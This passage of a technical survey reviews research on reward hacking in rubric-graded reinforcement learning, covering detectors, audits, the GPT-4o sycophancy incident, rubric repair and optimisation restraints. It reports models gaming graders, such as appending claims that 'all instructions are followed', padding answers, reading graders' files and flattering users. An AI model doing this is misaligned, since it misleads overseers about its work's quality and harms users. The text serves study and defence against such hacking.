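The test has two larger limitations. First, all six runs contained reward hacking, so the results give no false-alarm rate. CHERRL also had two runs in which the planted bias never spread, but the test did not include them. Second, RHDA searched complete logs after training had ended. During a live run, it would have no late responses to compare with early ones until the exploit had spread, so it would probably raise the alarm some time after onset. RHDA might also detect padding encouraged by an incomplete rubric, since padding changes the text over time too, but the researchers tested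 it only on planted judge biases.

Logs may contain too little information when the policy is an agent that uses tools. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model 40 records of agents' work, some with reward hacking and some without. The model classified only 36.4% correctly, missing most of the exploits and flagging most of the legitimate runs. It had the task, the agent's actions and the outcome, but not the grader's code or the evidence of how the outcome arose.

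Developers of large systems combine automatic searches with closer inspection. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits every one to three days, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions from 147 training environments. The audits search for known signs of cheating, such as reading the grader's files, and for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually come from giving the same answer every time. For the three best sessions in each environment, the auditors reconstruct the graded work and check what it does. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also reports regular audits, in which confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of sessions throughout training, though this figure excludes any hacking the audits missed.

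### Detectors for exploits someone already knows

Some newer detectors use the model's internal activations. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a classifier on the activations of two models, one trained only on examples of reward hacking and one trained on none. It then applies the classifier to models whose training data contained between 5% and 90% hacking examples. The classifier can work while a response is still being written, but training it requires existing examples of reward hacking.

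*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) instead groups responses by their gradients, which describe how training on each response would change the model. On one set of mathematics problems, the method reliably detected hacking from the earliest saved versions of the model, well before hacking became dominant at step 20. Detection accuracy fell once more than 90% of responses were hacking, because the grouping method tends to produce groups of similar size.

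A team can also estimate in advance when hacking will become common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built a simulator of how often a policy gives correct, hacking and other responses to each programming task. They fitted it to ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter policy, then predicted when at least half of a 4-billion-parameter policy's responses would be hacking. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five actual runs of the larger policy. The simulator depends on a detector that can already recognise the hack.

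Lyu and colleagues' measure of exposure can also be used to predict when exploitation will begin. In their main runs, a pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before the policy clearly began exploiting it, so exploitation of a pattern with twice the exposure began in about half the time. Before ten further runs, they recorded the period in which they expected each exploit to begin, and all nine of the exploits they correctly predicted began within those periods. The audit needs only 4,000 sampled responses, about 5% of the number in a training run, and a check of which patterns the judge accepts. It covers only the patterns on its list, all of which are judge errors.

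### Having a model write the exploit down

Prompt optimisation can reveal exploits that nobody has thought of, because people can read the instructions it produces. Biddulph and Carroll tested this with a reward that favoured agreeing with a user's delusional beliefs only if the user's history showed that they trusted AI. After reinforcement learning, the model's written reasoning rarely explained why it agreed with some users and corrected others, whereas the optimised prompts described the strategy explicitly.

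Across three tasks, prompts that caused frequent hacking mentioned the exploit more consistently than the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning also needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model doing the task as prompt optimisation did. Because the prompt describes whatever the reward favours, a reader could use it to find a judge error or an omission.

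The method can still miss exploits. In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so training may find exploits that the prompts don't reveal. An optimised prompt also doesn't need to include instructions for something the model already does. In an early version of one task, the model rarely criticised its own answers whatever its instructions were, so the prompts never included an instruction not to. Similarly, if a model is already long-winded, its prompt might never include an instruction to pad its answers.

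### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through testing. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory and used fresher data. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment covers several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward.

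The standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's written guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no test required for release measured it.

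OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' unease and released the update. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company could see from early use that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

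The episode looks more like a case of an incomplete rubric than of judge error. The ratings may have correctly recorded what users liked in the moment, but OpenAI wanted more than that. The A/B test had much the same limitation as the new reward because it also relied on users' approval. The expert testers could notice the problem because they weren't limited to a fixed measure, but their impressions were vague and had no agreed weight in the decision. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and committing to block releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good.

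### Choosing a combination of detectors

Judge errors take less effort to monitor than omissions. A team could track the self-internalisation gap and search the logs throughout training, have judges without the rubric compare a sample of answers every few tests, and ask experts to read the highest-scoring answers. It should also decide beforehand what result would stop the run, so that a rising score doesn't lead it to ignore a warning.

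| Method | What it needs | Cost | Can it find judge error? | Can it find an incomplete rubric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judges with the same rubric | Judges better than the training judge | High: 900 gradings per test for Mahmoud and colleagues | Yes, unless the judges share the error | No |
| Quoted evidence (*OPD Before RL*) | A judge that quotes its support | One more grading per answer | Yes, when support is missing | No |
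| Judges without the rubric | General instructions and the untrained model's answers | Moderate to high | Only mixed with other faults | Yes, if they value what is missing |
| Expert readers | Time and subject knowledge | Highest | Yes | Yes |
| Scores by group of criteria (Xia and colleagues) | Existing verdicts | Very low | No | Only criteria with too little weight |
| Self-internalisation gap | The rubric and the policy's probabilities | 3,000 responses per test, no judge | Yes, but not which criterion | No |
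| RHDA | Logged responses, rubrics and scores | About five cents per search | Yes, for planted biases | Untested |
| Detectors for known exploits | Examples or a list of patterns | Varies | Only known errors | Only known faults |
| Prompt optimisation (Biddulph and Carroll) | The reward and someone to read the prompt | Far below reinforcement learning | Yes, if the prompt mentions it | Yes, if the reader recognises it |
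| A/B test of user approval | Real users | Exposes users to the fault | Sometimes | Not if approval is what the reward already measures |

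## How far does changing the rubric limit divergence?

A team that detects divergence can change either what it rewards or how strongly it optimises. To change the reward, it can add or reword criteria, or make the judge stricter about giving credit. These changes usually improve the policy, though often by only a few points, and they can delay a decline in quality without preventing it.

### Ranking the best answers correctly

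A rubric can rank most answers correctly and still mislead a policy under strong optimisation, because by then the policy mostly writes answers that score near the top. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work this out for a policy trained to the optimum of its reward minus a KL penalty. As before, k is one divided by the penalty's weight, so a larger k means stronger optimisation. Suppose the quality of the starting policy's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the scorer hands out the same spread of scores but may attach them to the wrong responses. The KL divergence then depends only on k, and the average quality is

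k / (e^k − 1) × ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(ku) du,

where q(u) is the true quality of the responses that score u. An error at the top of the scale counts e^k times as much as the same error at the bottom, or about 150 times as much when k is 5.

The table applies this formula to three scorers. One makes no errors, one reverses the order of the worse half of the responses, and one reverses the order of the better half.

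| k | Divergence (nats) | No errors | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Reversing the ranking of the worse half of responses makes almost no difference, but reversing the ranking of the better half makes quality rise and then fall back towards its starting level. Zhang and colleagues also find that a scorer that ranks only the top 10% correctly comes close to the best possible result at moderate divergence.

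Generated rubrics tend to be weak at separating strong answers, which often tie. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt and then refine it using answers from models stronger than the policy. In each round, they scored all the candidate answers and had GPT-4.1 turn whatever distinguished the top two into a new or more precise criterion. In one medical case, two answers tied, but only one said that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, so GPT-4.1 made this a criterion.

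They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on several versions of these rubrics. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The win rates are against a stronger model of the same size, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. PRBench, like HealthBench, uses criteria written by experts.

| Rubric | Medical win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
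| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% | 26.9 |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% | 26.9 |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% | 28.4 |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5 | 48.9% | 29.6 |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% | 30.2 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which responses won, so that differences between two models' preferences wouldn't obscure the effect of refining the rubrics. The win rates therefore partly measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences. The benchmark gains are less dependent on GPT-4.1, but they are also smaller.

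In longer runs, the quality of policies trained on the original rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. The most refined rubrics kept quality up for much longer, but it still fell late in training. These rubrics also remained poor at ranking strong answers. Refinement raised their agreement with GPT-4.1 on which of two strong answers was better from 40.3% to only 47.9%, counting ties as errors.

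The formula weights an error by the score a response receives, regardless of its true quality. A worthless answer that the judge scores highly can therefore do more damage than a mistake in ranking two excellent ones. This workflow doesn't address that problem, and comparing answers from strong models is unlikely to expose it.

### Adding criteria during training

A rubric written in advance can't cover what nobody expected. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where a criterion gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid, but both get full marks.

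Their method, OnlineRubrics, looks for such differences at every training step. The current policy answers the prompt eight times, and so does a comparison policy, which is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. It then merges duplicates, which leaves about eight criteria. The judge scores the current policy's answers on both the new and the original criteria.

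Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria. The gradient that training follows then differs from the ideal one by at most

√(E‖∇ log π‖²) × total absolute weight of the unlisted criteria,

where the first factor measures how sensitive the policy's log-probabilities are to its parameters. The proof writes the difference as an average of each response's gradient times its missing reward, then separates the two factors with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers the bound. But a criterion that nobody cares about introduces a new error, and the bound assumes that the judge makes none.

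The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,500 general prompts with human-written rubrics. In both benchmarks, a model judge compares answers without the training rubric. The length-controlled figure corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
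| Untrained model | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| The same, plus a fixed list of general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| The same, plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| The same, plus criteria from comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Training on human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points, but correcting for length removes the whole gain. The correction also reduces the further gain from OnlineRubrics from 8.6 points to 2.4. A fixed list of requirements matched OnlineRubrics on the length-corrected win rate, and using comparisons with the untrained model did slightly better, at 31.5%. OnlineRubrics has a clearer lead on Arena-Hard. In a separate run on science and mathematics prompts, it raised GPQA-Diamond accuracy from 36.2% to 38.1%, a difference of about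 four questions.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, a model searches for material on each question and uses what it finds to write criteria that apply throughout training. During training, GPT-4.1 reads all the responses to a question, including the searches behind them, and proposes up to five more criteria, some for strengths and some for faults. The program then discards any added criterion on which every response scored the same and, of the rest, keeps those with the most varied scores.

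The fault criteria can penalise habits that no rubric author would think to forbid. In a small run on a request for a survey paper, some responses contained Python code, a known quirk of the underlying model family. The new criteria penalised the code, which became less common than under a fixed rubric. The criteria can also penalise an agent for copying search results word for word to make its citations look precise.

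Without the evolving criteria, the agent's average score was up to 2 points lower on three benchmarks with separate rubrics that people wrote or checked, and the gap widened as training went on. The full run of reinforcement learning raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so the evolving criteria probably account for a modest part of the improvement. One weakness is that the program deletes a criterion once every response passes it. When no response contains Python code, the program deletes the criterion against Python code, and GPT-4.1 would have to detect the habit again if it returned.

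Some methods train the rubric writer as well as the policy. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates both within each training step. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, first tried training one model in both roles, alternating on a fixed schedule. By step 1,000, 44% of test prompts had responses that all tied on score, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Their method, RACE, checks whether the responses to such a prompt really differ. If they do, it saves the prompt for retraining the rubric writer. RACE did better than the fixed schedule on all eight of their tasks.

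### Penalising known tricks

Faults are harder to list in advance than the contents of a good answer because they also depend on the policy and the judge. Python code appeared because of one model family's habits, and self-praise raises the score only if the judge accepts it. Gunjal and colleagues labelled criteria about mistakes "Pitfall", but these criteria seem to have added little. *ImpossibleRubrics* reports that attackers still exploited rubrics written from prompts with explicit safety guidance, so a general warning to the rubric writer isn't enough either.

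Teams tend to write negative criteria after they have seen a model exploit the rubric. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. In early runs, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. The researchers then added two criteria to every prompt: the response must contain no odd additions, such as long self-evaluation, and its last sentence must be complete.

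They report that adding the two criteria solved the problem, but their evidence is a comparison of example responses. When asked for five number jokes for a kindergarten class, the policy trained without the criteria followed nearly every joke with an explanation of how it met the requirements, then repeated the whole set more than once. The policy trained with them wrote only the five jokes.

The two criteria probably worked as well as they did because of how the reward combined them with the rest. A response earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a single line of self-praise reduced its reward to 0. Ryu and colleagues also added two criteria, for necessity and correctness, but scored them alongside a long list of required content, and precision barely improved. Self-praise is also much easier to leave out than every unnecessary sentence.

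He and colleagues also trained the judge on experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728. The complete method raised the share of responses that met every criterion in their own benchmark from 51.4% to 58.1%. On IFEval, where software checks whether responses follow the instructions, the score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0, though the model had little room to improve there. They didn't measure how much the two criteria contributed to either result.

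Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, counted how often models jump to a correct result without a valid derivation, a common fault in models trained only on final answers. A rubric that penalises logical flaws reduced these jumps by 71%. The share of problems from a mathematics competition that the model solved soundly at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

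### Giving credit only for what an answer contains

In Fan and Yoon's deletion test, most credits survived the removal of the content that should have earned them. Their training method, *MetaRubric*, has the judge give three scores for each criterion and uses the lowest:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support).

Satisfaction is how fully the answer meets the requirement, coverage is whether the required information or action is there at all, and support is whether evidence backs it up. If a criterion requires asking where the patient lives and the answer only says that guidelines vary by region, the judge may still give 1 for satisfaction. But coverage should be 0 because the answer never asks, so the credit is 0. An answer that gives the wrong sample size for a study passes on coverage but fails on satisfaction.

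The method also caps the reward at a score for how well the evidence supports the answer's claims overall, which discourages false statements that no criterion mentions. It then multiplies the result by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest of the answer's scores for relevance, coherence and concision, so a badly padded answer can lose up to half its reward. These two adjustments address omissions in the rubric, while the minimum addresses judge error.

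Fan and Yoon also pair each prompt with a copy that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age. Each version has its own rubric, so an answer that ignores the fact should lose credit on at least one version. On most tasks, a small separate model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's response, and its correct answers add to the reward. Between stages of training, the method gives more weight to criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that stop a minor requirement from outweighing an essential one.

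*MetaRubric* improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, by 6.00 to 20.40 points over ordinary GRPO. However, three other optimisation algorithms achieved most of that gain.

| Model | GRPO | Best of the other algorithms | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

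*MetaRubric* leads the best alternative by 0.2 to 1.8 points, with one training run per setting. The 20.40-point gain is due more to an unusually poor GRPO result with one model than to an unusually good *MetaRubric* result. The PubMedQA rubrics also included the correct answer, so this test resembles training on a task with checkable answers.

Fan and Yoon then removed parts of the method and retested the 4-billion-parameter model on the hardest HealthBench questions. Without the evidence checks, accuracy fell from 13.02 to 11.80. With the checks in place but the rubric's wording and weights frozen, it fell to 9.85, slightly below the 10.56 that ordinary GRPO achieved. The checks seem to help, but they don't explain most of the gain over ordinary GRPO.

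### Attacking the rubric before training

An attacker can look for worthless answers that score well before the policy finds them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, do this in rounds:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that should satisfy the whole rubric despite a serious defect.
2. A judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms that the defect is real and serious.
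3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The revision stands if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if several consecutive rounds produce no accepted revision. In a simple example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, and the repaired one also checks the location.

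Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the prompt favoured the better answer 70.1% of the time, those refined by the *Chasing the Tail* workflow 74.0%, and the repaired ones 77.1%. Both parts of the attack contributed: the figure was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria, not from adding more.

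Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies on each kind of rubric. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, they beat the next-best rubrics by 0.3 to 1.5 points. This supports the method but is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the researchers compared final policies and didn't track the gap between proxy score and quality during training.

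The method also depends on models recognising the defects, which *ImpossibleRubrics* shows can be uncertain. Its attackers exploited rubrics from eleven models on 8% to 26% of 150 unanswerable questions. On 45 of the hardest questions, they never succeeded against rubrics that followed a prepared statement of what the evidence allows, so a sound rubric was possible. But with one model's rubrics and the attackers' answers held fixed, the measured rate of exploitation ranged from 33.3% to 75.6% depending on the final checker. A repair loop that used the most lenient checker would leave many defects in place.

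### How independent the measured gains are

A higher score under a revised rubric could mean only that the policy has learned that rubric. The table therefore lists each method's gains on other measures, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Compared with | Known answers or software checks | Judges without the training rubric | Separate rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting strong answers | Rubrics from the prompt alone | – | 5 to 13 (GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics) | 5.1 in medicine, 3.3 in finance |
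| OnlineRubrics | Human-written rubrics | 0.6 to 1.9 | 2.4 on AlpacaEval with length control, 4.1 on Arena-Hard | – |
| Evolving criteria for research reports | Fixed criteria from a search | – | – | Up to 2 |
| Two criteria against tricks | The same training without them | Not measured | Example responses only | Not measured |
| MetaRubric | The best other algorithm | 0.2 to 1.8 | – | −0.3 to 0.7 on HealthBench |
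| Attack and repair | The next-best rubrics | – | 0.3 to 1.5 on AlpacaEval with length control | – |

Rubrics that weren't used in training help guard against judge error and narrow criteria, but they can still reward content over concision, as the training rubric does. The evidence for *DR Tulu* and for *MetaRubric*'s HealthBench results is essentially a higher score on such rubrics. Length-controlled comparisons are more informative about omissions, and they show small gains. None of these figures directly shows whether a remedy reduced judge error. A better test would be the share of criteria that the training judge passes and a stronger judge rejects, which *Rubric Dropout* tracks.

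### Rubrics that drift towards the policy

If a team revises a rubric using the policy's own answers, the rubric may come to favour whatever the policy already does. Suppose every answer to the bicarbonate question recommends the full 780 mEq. Comparing those answers could produce criteria about the layout or the clarity of the working, but nothing about a safer dose. OnlineRubrics is open to this problem because it instructs o3-mini to base each criterion on one of the answers rather than its own knowledge. New criteria also dilute the old ones, since the method adds about eight to general rubrics that contain 10.4 on average.

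Keeping the original criteria limits the damage when a rubric changes. Rezaei and colleagues tested their policies on new prompts using only human-written criteria, and scores were higher with OnlineRubrics than without it (63.2 against 61.0 on general prompts, and 41.5 against 39.2 on expert ones). The added criteria therefore didn't reduce performance on the human-written ones. Shao and colleagues also keep their original criteria, and their searches add facts that the policy may lack.

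*MetaRubric* has the strictest safeguards. A revision can clarify a requirement but can't change it, for example by replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". The revision must also bring the judge's verdicts closer to those of a reference panel on answers set aside for testing, and a separate review must confirm that it keeps the original meaning. These rules make drift less likely, but they preserve any omission in the original rubric.

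The revised rubrics may not be better in themselves. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter policy on the final HealthBench rubric, its accuracy was 9.04%, compared with 13.02% when the rubric changed during training and 10.56% for ordinary GRPO. They suggest that the sequence of revisions matters because each revision fits the errors the policy is making at the time. This is plausible, and it would mean that a rubric revised for one policy may be of little use to another.

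Known answers are a more reliable check on rubrics. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) rewards the rubric writer for criteria that are met more often when the final answer is correct, but this works only for tasks that have a correct answer. RACE uses a weaker check, the old rubric's own ranking. It rewards the rubric writer for widening the gap between two responses that the old rubric barely separated, while keeping their order. If the old rubric slightly preferred a padded answer, the rubric writer would lose reward for correcting that mistake. RACE's rubrics did better than those from the fixed schedule on two outside tests of judging, so such mistakes can't have dominated, but the reward doesn't discourage them.

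Methods that finish the rubric before training avoid drift because they never use the policy's answers, but for the same reason they can miss exploits that only the policy being trained would produce. A team could test the rubric for exploits and fix them before training, add criteria during training, and keep a separate, fixed set of expert-written criteria. If the score on the fixed set fell while the training score rose, the team would know that the revisions weren't preventing divergence and might be causing it.

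## How far does changing the optimisation limit divergence?

A team can also keep the rubric unchanged and change how it optimises the policy. It can keep the policy near its starting point, stop training sooner, avoid the very highest scores, or vary which criteria count between steps. These methods are easy to try because they need no new criteria, but most only slow or reduce the decline in quality.

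### Penalising divergence

The usual restraint is a KL penalty. In theory, the penalty's weight determines how far the policy moves along a fixed path, but not where the path leads. In the earlier example with three kinds of medical answer, a penalty weight of 1 gives an average true value of 3.10, and a weight of one third gives 2.30. The proxy score is always higher with the weaker penalty, so choosing well between the two weights requires some knowledge of the true values.

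Gao and colleagues found much the same when they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several penalty weights. The reference score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted like early stopping. For the same distance moved, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the reference score, which widened the gap between them. They warned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings.

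Two later experiments with model judges had similar results. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a judge that scored answers without reasoning first. They tried penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and scores from a stronger reference judge showed similar reward hacking with all five. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a weight of 0.04 restored the appropriateness of medical answers, but only because the policy had almost stopped learning. Its rubric coverage and answer length were also nearly the same as before training.

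The best evidence for the penalty comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained two small models on school mathematics problems. In some runs a program checked the answers, and in others a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which was given the correct answer, scored them from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of test problems the models solved. The last row shows results for their own method, gradient regularisation.

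| Training | 0.5 billion, judge | 1.5 billion, judge | 0.5 billion, program | 1.5 billion, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

With the judge, the larger model collapsed when there was no penalty, but scored 18 points above the untrained model when there was one. The penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points with the program, which is much harder to exploit.

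This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, since a penalty that only imitates early stopping would also compare well with a run that wasn't stopped early. Early stopping is a harder explanation to apply to another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues. They trained models on general instructions with a reward model, and used the win rate during training to decide when to stop each run. The penalty still raised the final win rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 44.2% to 52.8%, and those of two smaller models by 4 to 6 percentage points. A penalty can therefore sometimes do more than early stopping, but it is not a dependable defence.

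A limit on divergence also doesn't determine how the policy changes within that limit. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the scorer, and how extreme each exploit is. If the score has no ceiling, the policy can gain most under a fixed limit by making its exploits more extreme and letting quality fall. They note that a bounded reward prevents this, and an ordinary rubric score is bounded.

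### Stopping early

Early stopping works if quality has a peak and the team can find it. Mahmoud and colleagues, for instance, used their self-internalisation gap to choose stopping points where each policy was almost as good as at its best.

Their runs peaked well into training, but some runs have almost no peak. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that during 300 steps of ordinary rubric training on medical prompts, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. About three-fifths of the loss therefore came in the first sixth of training, and a team that stopped at step 50 would have a policy much worse than the untrained model on this measure. Early stopping therefore works better against judge errors that the policy exploits only after some training than against omissions that do harm from the start.

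### Avoiding narrow peaks in the score

Gradient regularisation doesn't hold the policy near its starting point. It steers the policy away from responses whose scores depend on small details. Suppose that adding a stray bracket moves a wrong answer from 1 to 5. The bracket hardly changes the quality of the answer, so the judge must be wrong about at least one of the two versions. Ackermann and colleagues argue that many exploits are narrow peaks of this kind, where a small change in the policy has a large effect on the score. They therefore maximise

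average proxy score − γ × ‖gradient‖²,

where the gradient measures how fast the average score changes with the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the restraint. To estimate the effect of the second term, the method calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, calculates the gradient again and compares the two. In one set of experiments this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

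The method did better than the KL penalty in every column of the table and raised the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate to 59.2%. The size of the gradient may also serve as a warning, because it increased when the policy began to fool the judge.

A related technique, the reference reset, keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. On a summarisation task, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, according to a reference reward model. The strongest model in the comparison gained nothing (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them). In theory, training with several resets has the same optimum as training once with a weaker penalty, but no fixed penalty matched the resets in practice. Ackermann and colleagues think resets work because the gradient shrinks late in each interval, which leaves the policy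 in a flatter region where the reward model is more accurate.

Their mathematical argument assumes that responses are continuous, which text is not, and covers only errors that form sharp peaks. They concede that the method could favour a region where the score is flat but wrong, though they know of no proxy with such a region. An incomplete rubric may well have one. If no criterion penalises padding, an answer with twenty unnecessary sentences scores the same as one with nineteen or twenty-one, so there is no sharp peak for the method to avoid.

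### Picking at random from the top

Most optimisers look for the highest-scoring response, which is where errors in the score do the most damage. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which instead picks at random from the top fraction of options. With a language model, this could mean drawing 100 responses and returning a random one of the ten with the highest scores. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) defines a similar agent that finds many options with at least a minimum reward and chooses one at random. This is likely to work well if far more of those options deserve their high reward than receive it because the reward signal is wrong.

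A quantiliser that keeps the top fraction q makes no response more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the starting policy. If one in 10,000 of the starting policy's answers would injure a patient, a quantiliser that keeps the top 10% will give such an answer at most once in 1,000 answers, whatever errors the scorer makes. Best-of-n has a similar limit, with n in place of 1/q. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. A KL penalty restrains only the average shift from the starting policy, so a few rare responses can still become far more common.

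Choosing the fraction still requires care, because a scorer like the earlier one can rank 99% of responses correctly but place a worthless 1% above all the rest.

| Fraction kept | Share of choices that are worthless | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 2% | 0.73 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.78 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.49 |
| 1% | 100% | 0 |

At a fraction of 10%, the quantiliser does slightly better than best-of-10, which averages 0.81. Below 10%, quality falls quickly. *Embedded Agency* criticises the method because lowering the fraction seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the method fails, possibly all at once. It adds that a quantilising agent has no particular reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds other agents. A quantiliser with a very small fraction may do no better than a single draw, by Kwa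 and colleagues' theorem on heavy-tailed errors.

A quantiliser can protect against a badly weighted rubric if the answers the rubric overrates are rare. In the earlier example, the harmful (9, 1) answer made up 0.01% of responses and the (6, 4) answer another 9.99%. A quantiliser that samples from the top 10% therefore returns the (6, 4) answer 999 times in 1,000, with an average true value of 3.18, while no KL penalty does better than about 3.12. But if the starting policy wrote the (9, 1) answer 10% of the time, the same quantiliser would always return it.

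### Combining several scorers

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, which typically differ in their random starting points or training data. The policy may receive the average score or the lowest one. If it receives the lowest, a response has to score well with every model to earn a high reward. Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that ensembles help mitigate overoptimisation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues, also from 2024, that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Ensembles take more computing because a team has to train and run every member.

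The remaining problem is error that the members share. Suppose each member's score is the true quality, plus an error common to all of them, plus an error of its own. Averaging m members divides the variance of the individual errors by m but leaves the shared error untouched. If all the quantities are normal and independent, the share of a score gain that is real is

V / (V + S + E/m),

where V is the variance of quality, S that of the shared error and E that of each member's own error. With V = 2 and S = E = 1, half of any gain is real with one member, 62.5% with five, and no more than two-thirds however many members the team adds. Taking the lowest score doesn't help either, because the shared error raises every member's score by the same amount. Nor do the members disagree more when the shared error is large, so their disagreement gives no warning of it.

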